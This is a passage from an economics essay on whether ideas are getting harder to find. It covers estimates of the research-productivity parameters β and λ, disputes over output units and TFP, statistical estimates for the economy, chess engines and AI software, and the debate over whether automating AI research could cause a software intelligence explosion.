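Ekerdt and Wu also give evidence about ability that doesn't depend on pay. Among young Americans first surveyed in 1997, scientists and engineers scored lower on a military aptitude test than those in a group first surveyed in 1979, while other workers' scores did not shift this way. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s collected about 43 percent fewer citations early in their careers than inventors who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of each patent. Ekerdt and Wu concede that the patent result could reflect differences in experience instead of ability,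 or the growing amount that newcomers must learn.

The direction of the correction is therefore more certain than its size. The correction also suggests that part of the historical decline in research productivity was temporary. Average ability falls while research takes in a rising share of the workforce, and stops falling when that share levels off, even if the number of researchers keeps growing with the population. Copies of an AI system wouldn't become less able as their number grew, so the corrected β is probably a better guide to what they could add.

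### Duplicated work

The duplication parameter, λ, accounts for overlap in researchers' work, separately from their ability. If the population doubles and the same share of people work in research, their average ability stays the same, but twice as many people may chase the same results. Ekerdt and Wu therefore treat a λ below one as a permanent drag on research. They also argue that pay data can separate duplication from talent, because duplicated work doesn't widen the spread of researchers' earnings.

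λ can equal one even when some researchers repeat each other's work. If a fifth of all research is wasted on duplication whatever the size of the field, doubling the number of researchers still doubles the number of useful results. λ falls below one only when the wasted share grows with the field. Bloom and colleagues cite a model by Joseph Zeira in which companies race for the same patents and duplicate each other's work, yet λ is one.

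Bloom and colleagues justify a baseline of λ = 1 partly by claiming that spending already adjusts for talent. Ekerdt and Wu's work weakens that claim. Bloom and colleagues also claim that duplication fades when a field grows slowly. This is more convincing, because newcomers have time to find problems of their own, but it doesn't establish that λ is exactly one.

As a check, Bloom and colleagues recalculate everything with λ at 3/4. This removes a quarter of the growth in effort from each decline:

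| Case | Yearly change in research productivity, λ = 1 | λ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | −6.8% | −5.1% |
| Corn, broad count | −6.2% | −5.2% |
| New drugs | −3.5% | −2.0% |
| All cancers, publications | −0.6% | +0.4% |
| Sales of listed companies | −11.1% | −9.4% |

Only the cancer result changes direction, and it originally showed the smallest decline. Bloom and colleagues note that even halving every growth rate, which they call an extreme adjustment, would not change the nature of their results.

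The research needed for a steady pace depends on β ÷ λ. For chips this ratio is 0.19 with either value of λ, because the whole decline comes from growing research. For corn the lower λ raises the ratio from 4.5 to about 5.0. About a third of corn's decline comes from slowing yields, which λ doesn't affect, and offsetting this part takes more research when λ is lower. Research on corn would then have to grow by 6.9 percent a year, instead of 6.2 percent, to hold its old pace.

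Correcting for both talent and duplication can count the same loss twice. In Ekerdt and Wu's data, the number of researchers rises sixfold. Useful effort rises 3.8-fold after correcting for duplication with a λ of 3/4, threefold after correcting for talent, and only 2.3-fold after both corrections. Using both is justified if the 3/4 measures duplication alone, but if it comes from comparing headcounts with results, it already includes some of the decline in average talent.

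Identical copies of an AI system would not dilute talent, so counting them would require no correction for that. They might need a larger correction for duplication, because they might repeat each other's work more often than people with different training do, especially if a field added them all at once.

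## How far does the result depend on the unit of output?

Estimates of research productivity depend on how economists measure progress as well as on how they count researchers. Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentages for chips, crops, companies and the whole economy, but in added years of life for medicine. Guzey and colleagues mainly object to this inconsistency. They argue that nobody knows whether an idea typically improves a technology by a fixed percentage, by a fixed amount or in some other way, and that the assumption economists choose determines whether ideas seem to be getting harder to find.

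### Fixed amounts and fixed percentages

If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors to a chip, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold, because chips gained about 1.16 million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. If each idea instead adds a fixed percentage, research productivity fell 18-fold over the same period. Both assumptions fit the same transistor counts, so the counts can't be used to choose between them.

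The two results look contradictory, but they follow from the same β. With λ at one, multiplying the idea production function by A gives the amount added each year:

yearly increase in A = α × S × A^(1−β)

If β is between zero and one, a rise in A lowers the percentage gain per researcher and raises the absolute gain. For chips, A rose 1.16 million-fold and β is about 0.2, so the percentage gain per researcher fell 18-fold and the absolute gain rose 64,000-fold.

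Guzey and colleagues illustrate the same point with invented numbers for wheat. Yields start at 100 bushels an acre, the number of researchers stays constant, and growth slows from 3 to 2 percent a year over 40 years. Research productivity falls by a third if growth is measured in percentages, but rises by 80 percent if it is measured in bushels, because the annual gain increases from 3 bushels to 5.4 (2 percent of the final yield). Yields grow 2.7-fold over the period, which makes β about 0.4.

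The reversal depends on β being below one, which is unusual in the original study. The table converts several results from the 2017 working paper into fixed units by dividing each fall in research productivity by the growth of A. The corn and wheat figures use the broad count of research.

| Field | Growth of A | Research productivity in percentages | Research productivity in fixed units | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
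| Chips | 1.16 million-fold | 18-fold fall | 64,000-fold rise | 0.2 |
| Sales of listed companies | 7.5-fold | 9.2-fold fall | 1.2-fold fall | 1.1 |
| US economy | 3-fold | 41-fold fall | 14-fold fall | 3.4 |
| Wheat | 1.4-fold | 3.8-fold fall | 2.7-fold fall | 3.7 |
| Corn | 1.75-fold | 12-fold fall | 7-fold fall | 4.5 |

Measuring output in fixed amounts reverses the result only for chips, where a fixed number of transistors is a poor unit. A thousand more transistors would have been a large improvement on Intel's 8008, an early processor with 3,500, but would make almost no difference to a chip with billions. For corn and the economy, where a fixed amount is a more natural unit, research productivity still falls steeply.

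### Why does medicine use different units?

Bloom and colleagues justify measuring gains in life expectancy in years on the grounds that it has risen in a nearly straight line. Guzey and colleagues reply that crop yields and American TFP have also risen in nearly straight lines, yet the study measures their growth in percentages. Of the study's four main subjects, only transistor counts grew exponentially. Guzey and colleagues also doubt that the rise in life expectancy is linear, since it was about twice as fast before 1950 as after.

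The complaint about consistency is fair, but using years instead of percentages didn't help the study's conclusion. American life expectancy rose by about 8 percent between 1975 and 2006, so a one-year gain was a slightly smaller percentage at the end than at the start. With percentages, the 1.2-fold fall in research productivity for all cancers, measured by publications, would be about 1.3-fold.

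Guzey and colleagues find a 1.9-fold fall in research productivity when they use percentages, with medical output rising 2.2-fold and research 4.2-fold. Bloom and colleagues find rises of 2.9-fold and 3.5-fold for cancer publications, which imply a 1.2-fold fall. Most of the gap between the two estimates must therefore come from something other than the unit.

They also try a logarithmic unit, in which life expectancy is the natural logarithm of the number of ideas. Each extra year of life then takes about 2.7 times as many ideas as the year before. They use this unit because the risk of dying rises faster and faster with age, so each added year should be harder to gain. On this assumption, research productivity rose 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006.

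That shows how much the choice of formula matters, but it is weak evidence that medical ideas became easier to find. The factor of 2.7 depends on measuring life expectancy in years. If it were measured in decades, each extra decade would take 2.7 times as many ideas, and the correction would nearly disappear. Applying the formula in years to the whole rise in American life expectancy, about 5.6 years, would multiply measured output more than 200-fold. Guzey and colleagues' two results differ by a factor of only 2.3, so they must have applied the logarithm to a much smaller gain.

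Guzey and colleagues also claim that choosing units to fit past progress fixes idea output in advance, so that measured research productivity depends only on the number of researchers. This is true for chips, where Bloom and colleagues assume constant growth of 35 percent a year, but not elsewhere, since measured output rose for all cancers combined and fell for breast cancer and corn. Even for chips, Bloom and colleagues could have found constant research productivity if the industry had kept up Moore's law without hiring more researchers.

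### Ideas or exponential growth?

In a 2021 reply that Guzey and colleagues printed with their essay, Bloom and colleagues answered the objection about units. They said that ideas have no natural unit, and that they study exponential growth because rising living standards ultimately depend on it. They added that any field with linear progress strengthens their case, because if research has to grow exponentially just to keep progress linear, keeping progress exponential must be harder still.

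The reply is right about the question it addresses. Guzey and colleagues themselves write that the form of an idea is irrelevant to whether a constant number of researchers can sustain constant exponential growth. Only the number of researchers and the growth rate matter, and the evidence on both is clear.

The estimates use percentages because Romer's model, the theory under test, makes its prediction about percentage growth. Brad DeLong, an economist at Berkeley, asked why this should be the benchmark when he linked to the working paper (DeLong (2017), in *Should-Read*). *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*, a draft essay about growth theory, uses an analogy to explain why the benchmark seems strange to outsiders. A company starts with five salespeople who each sell $1 million a year, and it doubles its sales and its staff every year, so each person still sells $1 million.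 But if "sales productivity" meant the company's growth rate divided by its number of salespeople, it would halve every year, and a sales manager would call the definition nonsense.

That mismatch between the technical and ordinary meanings is the critics' strongest point. They quote an article for *MIT Sloan Management Review* in which Bloom and colleagues told managers that "unique, original, and untapped ideas are getting more expensive to find." The reply doesn't defend that sentence. The study doesn't measure original ideas, so its data can't show that scientists are running out of inspiration, as a reader might conclude from the article.

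### Has productivity grown in a straight line?

*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) has since formally tested the claim that TFP grows linearly. (The first author is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not Charles Jones of the original study.) The paper compared an additive model, in which TFP rises by a similar amount each year, with an exponential model, in which it rises by a similar percentage. Both the amount and the percentage can drift over time. The test was which model better predicted TFP ten years ahead, using American data from 1890 to 2022.

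The additive model started with only a 10 percent probability of being right. That probability stayed near 10 percent until about the 1970s, then climbed to almost 100 percent. The model's typical forecast error was about a third smaller than the exponential model's. Since 1947, American TFP has risen each year by roughly 2.5 percent of its 1947 level, so once TFP had doubled, after 40 years, the same yearly gain was only 1.25 percent of the current level. On this view, productivity growth has slowed in percentage terms because TFP rises by a constant amount each year from an ever higher level.

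The additive model also had smaller errors in 22 of 23 countries, although the exception is Ireland in the text and Greece in the results table. The abstract of an NBER version by Jones and colleagues makes the strong claim only for the United States and describes the foreign data as consistent with it.

The linear trend in TFP has breaks. Yearly gains in American TFP more than tripled between the early twentieth century and 1950, and Philippon's earlier work finds another break around 1830. *Is growth linear not exponential*, a review of that work, calls the twentieth-century evidence compelling but describes the model over longer periods as piecewise linear. If the yearly gain jumps every century or so, very long-run growth may still look closer to exponential.

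Jones and colleagues infer that φ is close to zero in the aggregate, which means a β near one. This conflicts with the estimate of 3.4 because the two treat research effort differently. A constant yearly increase in A requires S^λ × A^(1−β) to stay constant. If β is one, the second term drops out and S^λ must stay constant. Measured research effort rose 23-fold, so a β of one requires either that true effort hardly grew or that the extra researchers added nothing. If the 23-fold rise is real and λ is one, linear growth that triples TFP implies a β of about 3.9.

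Jones and colleagues question the research data, since formal spending covers only part of innovative activity and figures from before the Second World War are scarce. But unmeasured activity would have to have shrunk enough to offset a 23-fold rise in measured research. They acknowledge that additive growth does not solve the puzzle of falling research productivity. Linear growth mostly supports Bloom and colleagues' reply, because it means that a huge expansion of research produced only a constant yearly gain.

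### Can β be compared across fields?

The choice of unit affects comparisons between fields even when it doesn't change the direction of the trend. Suppose that what people care about is not A but some quality Q that rises with it, where Q = A^k. When A rises by 1 percent, Q rises by about k percent, so:

growth rate of Q = k × growth rate of A = k × α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Since A^(−β) is the same as Q^(−β/k), this becomes:

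growth rate of Q = (k × α) × S^λ × Q^(−β/k)

The β for Q is therefore β/k. If a chip's speed rose with the square root of its transistor count, k would be 1/2, and the same research history would give a β of 0.4 for speed and 0.2 for transistors.

The same problem arises within TFP. Economists can define technology as a multiplier on everything that labor and capital produce, or as a multiplier on labor alone. If capital's weight in production is one third, the second measure grows 1.5 times as fast as the first, and its β is a third lower. The same data that give an estimate of 3.4 under the first definition would give 2.3 under the second.

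Any ranking of fields by β therefore depends partly on the unit used to measure each field's output. Transistors have a β of 0.2 and TFP has a β of 3.4, but this doesn't mean that chips are 17 times easier to improve than the economy. The two values would match if k were about 0.06, which means that doubling the number of transistors made a chip about 4 percent more useful. That seems too low, given how much computers have improved, but no one has measured k for transistors.

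Measuring output by the chip industry's TFP instead of transistors offers a rough check. If TFP were a fixed power of transistor density, research productivity would fall at the same rate on both measures. On the narrow count of research, the 8-fold fall measured in transistors is equivalent to about 5.6-fold over 36 years, close to the 5-fold fall that Bloom and colleagues report with industry TFP over the same length of time. However, their slides list a yearly decline of only 3.2 percent beside the 5-fold figure, which would give a fall of about 3-fold over 36 years, so the result of the check depends on which figure is right.

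### The research needed to repeat the past

A change of unit leaves the growth of research needed for a steady pace unchanged. Switching from A to Q divides β by k and multiplies the growth rate by k, so k cancels:

growth rate of S = (β/k) × (k × growth rate of A) ÷ λ = β × growth rate of A ÷ λ

For chips, the estimated decline in research productivity is 6.8 percent a year whether output is measured in transistors, speed or any other power of A. If the pattern since 1971 continued, 21 more doublings over another 43 years would take another 18-fold increase in research. What's New Under the Sun similarly describes the study's finding as a rise in the research needed for further improvement.

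The same cancellation applies to the gain from a permanent doubling of research. If k were 0.06, the same chips that had 32 times as many transistors would be 23 percent more useful, which equals the gain for the economy.

The unit matters again when someone decides what counts as a steady pace in the future. Someone who wants TFP or yields to rise by the same amount each year, rather than the same percentage, needs S^λ to rise as fast as A^(1−β) falls:

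growth rate of S = (β − 1) × growth rate of A ÷ λ

With λ at one and the historical growth rates, research effort in the American economy must grow 3.6 percent a year to add the same amount to A each year, compared with 5.1 percent to keep A growing at a constant percentage rate. For corn, the figures are 4.9 and 6.2 percent. The requirement for constant yearly gains would ease as A grew, because the same gain becomes a smaller percentage. For chips the formula gives a negative number, since far fewer researchers each year could add the same number of transistors as the year before. But corn and the economy need steadily more research even to keep yearly gains constant.

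### Does TFP measure innovation?

The individual cases can't show whether research productivity is falling overall, because new fields may replace exhausted ones. Nicholas Bloom told the economist Tyler Cowen in an interview that individual areas obviously slow down, and that the open question is whether enough new ones appear. The answer for the whole economy therefore depends on total factor productivity, which Guzey and colleagues say economists should never use to measure innovation.

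American TFP fell by about 2 percent from 1973 to 1982. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose 16 percent, and life expectancy rose 2.6 years. Putting the fall in TFP into the study's formula gives negative research productivity, which would mean that research had reduced the level of technology.

This is a good argument against using TFP over short periods. The comparison extends into a deep recession, when factories stood partly idle, and output per unit of capital falls in a recession regardless of technological progress. Bloom and colleagues compare averages over whole decades, and their longest comparison spans about 70 years, so recessions affect their result much less.

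Recessions can't explain why TFP fell in other countries. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its real GDP per person doubled. Japan's was lower in 2009 than in 1990, and Britain's and France's were lower in 2019 than in 2003. These countries didn't lose technology, but TFP also falls when capital and workers end up in the wrong companies, or when regulations and institutions get worse. A commenter on *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* makes the same point about Venezuela, whose TFP dropped without the country losing any ideas. The draft itself notes that an idea affects TFP only once it is in wide use.

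A single country's TFP therefore reflects how well people use technology as much as how much technology exists. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that some American TFP growth may come from moving resources between companies, but they argue that reasonable corrections would not change their result. Their arithmetic supports the direction of that result, a fall in research productivity. Research in the 2000s was 23 times its 1930s level, so if research productivity had stayed constant, true innovation would have raised output by about 42 percent a year, compared with the measured 1 percent. TFP also responds to research in the factory data of Ando and colleagues.

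Free digital goods are harder to dismiss, because research on them counts as effort while much of their value never counts as output. Guzey and colleagues suppose that Google earns $5 a month from a user who gets $500 of value from its search engine. Wikipedia is an even clearer case because it has almost no revenue, whereas sales of the printed *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which ended in 2012, counted toward GDP. Replacing *Britannica* with Wikipedia gave readers far more information but lowered measured output.

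To show how much the statistics miss, Guzey and colleagues ask a reader who earns $200,000 whether they would give up the internet or half their salary. Anyone who would give up the salary values the internet at $100,000 a year or more. Adding that minimum to the reader's income over 30 years would mean the statistics missed about 1.35 percentage points of growth a year. If everyone had gained in the same proportion since 1990, research productivity in the American economy would have fallen about 18-fold instead of 41-fold, and β would be about 2.2 instead of 3.4.

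That correction is probably too large. The question is aimed at economists and software engineers, who use the internet more than most people. The calculation also assumes that earlier statistics missed nothing, although radio was free to its listeners too and penicillin was worth far more to patients than its price. If the statistics missed as much growth in the 1930s as in the 2000s, adding 1.35 points to every decade would leave a fall of about 31-fold. β would still drop, to about 1.7, because the same decline would be spread over much faster growth in A.

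## Can the parameter be estimated statistically?

Nearly every estimate of β so far comes from a division, which gives no margin of error. Bloom and colleagues' accounting makes no allowance for chance, so a recession or a lucky invention at either end of the period changes β as if ideas had become harder or easier to find. A statistical method would try to separate chance from diminishing returns. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, compare four methods in *Estimating Idea Production* and apply them to real data.

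### Dividing growth rates

The simplest method needs only two numbers. If a field's research and technology both grow at constant rates, the steady-pace condition gives:

growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of S = λ ÷ β

Economists call this ratio the returns to research effort, or r. A permanent doubling of research eventually multiplies the technology level by 2^r. If λ is one, β is 1/r. From 1948 to 2014, American TFP grew by 1.41 percent a year and research by 5.15 percent, so r is 0.27 and β is 3.7. The accounting method gave a β of 3.4 in the 2017 working paper and, according to Erdil and colleagues, 3.1 in the 2020 version.

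The ratio of technology growth to research growth misleads when a field isn't in a steady state. Suppose a field stops expanding its research. Its technology keeps improving for a while, more slowly each year, so the calculation divides a positive growth rate by zero and r comes out infinite.

Bloom and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing growth at the beginning and end of a period, which allows for a slowdown. But they have to assume a value for λ. Erdil and colleagues find that an approximation in this method biases the American β by only a few percent. They still advise against using it, because anyone who assumes a value for λ can solve the equation for β without the approximation.

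### Many pairs of λ and β fit the same history

Suppose research doubles every 10 years and the technology level doubles every 30 years, so research rises 8-fold each time technology doubles. With λ = 1 and β = 3, the extra research multiplies the growth rate by 8 and diminishing returns divide it by 8, so growth stays at 2.3 percent a year. With λ = 1/2 and β = 3/2, both factors are 2.8, and growth again stays at 2.3 percent. Growth is also constant if both parameters are zero, which would mean that technology improves at the same rate regardless of research.

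No statistical method can choose between these pairs, because they produce identical histories. They differ in what would happen if the field suddenly doubled its research, on top of its usual growth:

| λ | β | Immediate increase in the pace of progress | Years until half the increase is gone | Eventual gain in technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 100% | 6 | 26% |
| 1/2 | 3/2 | 41% | 15 | 26% |
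| 1/4 | 3/4 | 19% | 35 | 26% |
| 0 | 0 | none | – | none |

The history determines the eventual gain, provided that research has some effect, but not how quickly it arrives.

Real data are never perfectly smooth, and the irregularities carry some information. Erdil and colleagues use a rule of thumb to estimate how much. If the logarithms of research and technology have a correlation of ρ, the number of observations useful for separating λ from β is multiplied by 1 − ρ². For the American economy ρ is about 0.974, so 67 years of data provide about three useful observations.

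### Three ways to use the irregularities

Regression uses the logarithm of the idea production function:

log(growth rate of A) = log α + λ × log S − β × log A + error

Ordinary least squares then finds the values that fit best and gives each a margin of error. The method fails if technology stands still or declines, because its growth rate is then zero or negative and has no logarithm. American TFP fell between 1976 and 1983, so Erdil and colleagues could not use regression for the American economy. Measuring growth over longer intervals can remove the declines, but research then changes too much within each interval for the approximation to hold.

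Maximum likelihood estimation allows for declines by including randomness in the equation itself:

dA/A = α × S^λ × A^(−β) × dt + σ × S^(λ/2) × A^(−β/2) × dW

The first term is the usual equation over a short time dt. In the second, dW is a random shock and σ sets its typical size. When more research raises expected progress by some factor, the random part grows only by the square root of that factor, just as quadrupling the number of coin tosses only doubles the typical gap between heads and tails. A computer searches for the values of α, λ, β and σ that make the observed history most probable.

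This method needs a lot of data and a correct description of the randomness. For example, the description must specify whether researchers working at the same time have good and bad luck together or independently. Erdil and colleagues report that this choice changes the estimates substantially, and theory gives little guidance on which description is right.

Bayesian methods can produce an estimate from even a single observation. They start from a prior, a range of values judged plausible before seeing the data, and narrow that range according to how well each value explains the data. Their weaknesses are that the prior affects the answer and that scarce data cannot show whether the model is wrong.

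### The American economy

Using maximum likelihood on the American data, Erdil and colleagues estimate a β of 5.4 and a λ of 1.3, with standard errors of about 2.5 and 0.8. These margins are wide enough to include almost any value in the literature. When they refit the model to 100 resampled versions of the data and exclude the six refits in which more research slowed progress, they get an r of about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.056. This means β is about four times λ, which implies slightly steeper diminishing returns than the accounting estimates do.

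The data don't clearly show that research affects TFP at all. A model in which λ is zero fits only slightly worse, and not significantly so (p = 0.13). Erdil and colleagues argue that any measure of research should at least pass this test before economists rely on it. They conclude that the result strengthens the objections of Guzey and colleagues, who doubted that the study had counted the right research.

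The test is weaker evidence against Bloom and colleagues than this suggests, because it has the equivalent of only three observations and would rarely detect a real effect. The same data are as compatible with a λ of one as with zero. Evidence that research raises productivity has to come from elsewhere, such as the factory data of Ando and colleagues. But economists who cite a β of 3.4 for the whole economy are relying on an assumption about λ that isn't tested by these data.

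### A chess engine

Computer chess gives better data. Contributors have improved Stockfish, a free chess program, in hundreds of small steps since 2013 and measured its playing strength at each stage. Erdil and colleagues convert strength into software efficiency by treating a gain of about 100 rating points as equal to a doubling of computing speed. They measure research effort by the number of tests completed each day on the network where contributors try out changes.

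The estimates are 0.48 for β and 0.39 for λ, with standard errors of 0.07 and 0.08. The standard errors are small because testing rose and fell while the program kept improving, so the two series are much less correlated than in the American data. The estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency, 55 percent a year, by that of testing, 23 percent, gives 2.4 instead. At an r of 0.83, testing that grows by 23 percent a year can sustain only about 19 percent growth in efficiency. The fitted model therefore implies that Stockfish was far from a steady state and that its progress should have been slowing.

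The evidence that testing matters is significant (p = 0.004) but not overwhelming. The model with research, fitted to the first 80 percent of the data, made the remaining 20 percent about 16 times more probable than a model without it. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because people may run more tests when the program is already improving quickly. Economists usually deal with this by finding an instrument, something that affects progress only by changing the amount of research. Erdil and colleagues looked for one but found none they trusted.

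### Other kinds of software

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement, so they used the Bayesian method. They measured research effort by the number of people who published papers on each subject. The table gives r for all six cases. The ranges for the American economy and chess are rough 90 percent intervals calculated from the standard errors.

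| Field | r from growth rates | r from statistical method | 90% range | β ÷ λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.16–0.34 | 4.0 |
| Computer chess | 2.4 | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 | 1.2 |
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 0.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 0.6 |
| Logic solvers | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 0.3 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 0.9 |

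Reinforcement learning trains programs by trial and error, logic solvers check whether a set of conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming finds the best way to allocate limited resources. The ranges for λ and β are far wider than those for r. For computer vision, for example, β could be anywhere from 0.22 to 4.05.

The Bayesian results mostly stay close to the simple ratios, partly because Erdil and colleagues chose a prior in which the typical outcome is steady exponential growth of both research and technology, and the simple ratio is correct in that case. The data are also limited. The estimate for logic solvers assumes that their efficiency doubled every two years. That figure combines the two-year doubling of Moore's law with a paper's finding that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

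Returns to research effort still seem to diminish less steeply in software than in the American economy. The interval for every kind of software except linear programming lies entirely above the economy's. The choice of units affects this comparison, as it does for chips.

### What older studies found

Economists had been estimating idea production functions by regression long before this. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects results from studies published since the 1980s, many of which measure new ideas by patents. Most of the studies put λ between 0.1 and 0.5. Their estimates of φ, the effect of existing knowledge on the number of new ideas, range from almost zero to 1.44. Since β is 1 − φ, β ranges from about −0.4 to about 1.

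Two reviews combine many such estimates. Neves and Sequeira (2018), in *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, conclude that φ is high but below one, so β is positive but small. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, study λ and find what Erdil and colleagues describe as fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research.

The accounting method assumes that λ is one and gives a β above 3 for the economy, while the regressions give values well below one for both. If λ is 0.4 and φ is 0.9, then β is 0.1 and r, the ratio of λ to β, is 4, about 15 times the American estimate. Smooth data do determine this ratio, so the difficulty of separating λ from β can't explain the gap.

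The measure of output probably explains much of it. Fort and colleagues found that patents per researcher have fallen less than growth per researcher. Regressions on patents can also exaggerate φ. Suppose one country has always produced ten times as many patents a year as another because it is larger and its companies patent more readily. Its stock of past patents is also ten times as large, so a regression that doesn't control for these differences would attribute the higher output to the stock and give a φ near one, even if past patents contributed nothing. Averaging many studies with the same bias would not remove it.

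### AI research since 2025

Recent estimates mostly concern AI software, because r = 1 is an important threshold there. If AI systems did all the research, and better software let a company run proportionally more of them, S would rise in step with A. Progress would then accelerate when λ exceeded β, that is, when r exceeded one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

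Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied the Bayesian method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper by AI researchers and economists, reports that their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, but the intervals for the other two fields extend below one.

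Ho and Whitfill also estimated r for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025 by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. They assumed that computing power accounts for two thirds of research effort and staff for one third. Their figures imply continuous growth rates of about 1.1 a year for software efficiency and 1.15 for research effort, which gives an r of about 0.96.

These estimates describe a period when companies expanded staff and computing power together. If AI added researchers but computing power stayed fixed, and effort still depended two thirds on computing, doubling the researchers would raise effort by only 26 percent. Ho and Whitfill calculate that every estimate of r would then fall to a third of its value, which puts them all below one. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily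 researchers can replace computing power, using data from four AI companies. They found that the two are good substitutes under one specification, but that under another, in which experiments have to grow along with the largest models, neither is much use without the other.

The growth rates are uncertain as well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of annual growth in frontier AI software efficiency that range from 2.5-fold for the initial training of models to 10-fold for the whole development process. If staff grew 2.5-fold a year and computing power 3.3-fold, with the same weights as before, research effort grew about 3-fold. The simple ratio is then between 0.8 and 2.1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a growth rate of 0.92 for software efficiency and 0.86 for research labor, which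 implies an r just above one, but its range for the efficiency growth rate alone is 0.42 to 2.02.

Some of the measured progress may not come from research effort in the usual sense. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of this progress might reflect better training data, or a handful of innovations that help much more at large scale. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such innovations would make their estimates of r too high, because gains that depended on more computing power would be attributed to research. They also list reasons the estimates could be too low, such as leaving out improvements made after a model's initial training.

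Even an accurate estimate of r would not determine how fast any acceleration would be. Chan and colleagues use averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β to calculate that progress would become ten times faster in about 17 months if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back. Halving both λ and β leaves r unchanged and fits smooth historical growth equally well, but increases the calculated time to about 32 months.

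Modelers need separate values of λ and β anyway, so they borrow them. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes an r of 1.25 from software research and divides a λ of 0.4 by it to get a β of 0.32. That λ is close to the estimate for the chess program Stockfish, where it describes how the program responds to more testing.

### Sudden changes in research

A sudden change in research funding could separate λ from β. In the earlier example, a field that doubled its research would speed up by 100 percent if λ were one and by 19 percent if it were 1/4. How quickly the extra speed faded would show β. The change would have to be unrelated to the field's prospects, and the results would have to arrive soon enough for economists to tell them apart from other changes. The results of farm research and of the 1971 expansion of cancer research arrived too slowly for this.

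None of the estimates of β above relies on such a change within a single field. Ando and colleagues come closest by using changes in research tax credits, but their data cover all of American manufacturing and measure how a company's productivity responds to its own research. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) cites a study that uses laboratory disasters to estimate the returns to physical capital in research. That approach could help measure how much research depends on equipment, but it would not be enough by itself to estimate β.

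AI companies could create the changes themselves. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group improves the software, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying both labor and computing power. Within months, such an experiment could measure the immediate response to more research. Measuring β would take longer, because the software has to improve substantially before diminishing returns show up, and testing whether the improvements work at the largest scale would take as much computing power as training a leading model.

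## Do costs fall because of research or because of production experience?

Every estimate of β so far rests on the assumption that a field's progress comes from research, but some of it may come from production experience. In 1936, the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that a plant's cost of building a given airplane falls as it builds more of them, and later writers extended the idea to whole industries. If they are right, part of the progress that Bloom and colleagues attribute to researchers came from production experience, and hiring more researchers without making more products would lead to less progress than β implies.

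### The experience curve

Wright's proposal is now called an experience curve:

unit cost = c₀ × Z^(−b)

Z is cumulative production, the number of units ever made. c₀ is the cost of the first unit, and b determines how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of Z multiplies cost by 2^(−b), so cost falls by the same percentage each time, which is 20 percent when b is 0.32. Solar modules have roughly followed that curve since the 1970s, according to *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018).

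Suppose a product costs $100 when an industry has made 1,000 units, and its cost falls 20 percent each time cumulative production doubles. It costs $80 at 2,000 units, $64 at 4,000 and about $11 after ten doublings, at roughly a million units. The next 20 percent cut takes another million units, so the experience curve also has diminishing returns. It has the same form as the knowledge-stock model of farm research, with production in place of research and no obsolescence.

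### Why steady growth hides the cause

If cumulative production doubles every two years, a 20 percent learning curve means that cost falls 20 percent every two years. Clancy imagines a world in which solar panels get cheaper at that rate no matter how many the industry makes. If production grew the same way in both worlds, their cost and production records would be identical.

Research can explain the same records. Let A be the amount of product that a dollar buys, so that a 20 percent fall in cost raises A by 25 percent. If research effort grows as fast as cumulative production, each doubling of research effort also coincides with a 25 percent gain in A. The returns to research effort, r, are then 0.32, and with λ at one, β is 3.1. The same fall in cost therefore fits both a 20 percent experience curve and a research model with a β of 3.1. Smooth growth prevents economists from telling the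 two explanations apart for the same reason that it prevents them from separating λ from β.

Cheaper products also sell better, so falling costs can raise production instead of the other way around. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, built a simple model of this problem. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) restate it in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, a study of military production in the Second World War. Cost falls by a rate a each year for reasons unrelated to production, and also falls with experience according to the true b. Demand grows by a rate d each year at constant prices, and rises by ε percent for every percent that the price falls. Anyone who fits an experience curve to the results will find:

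apparent b = (a + b × d) ÷ (a × ε + d)

Suppose experience has no effect on cost, so b is zero, and other sources of progress cut cost by 5 percent a year. Demand grows by 10 percent a year, plus another 5 percent because of the lower price. Production then grows by 15 percent a year and doubles every 4.6 years, and cost falls by about 21 percent per doubling. The data would fit a textbook experience curve even though experience had no effect.

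### Does production or time predict costs better?

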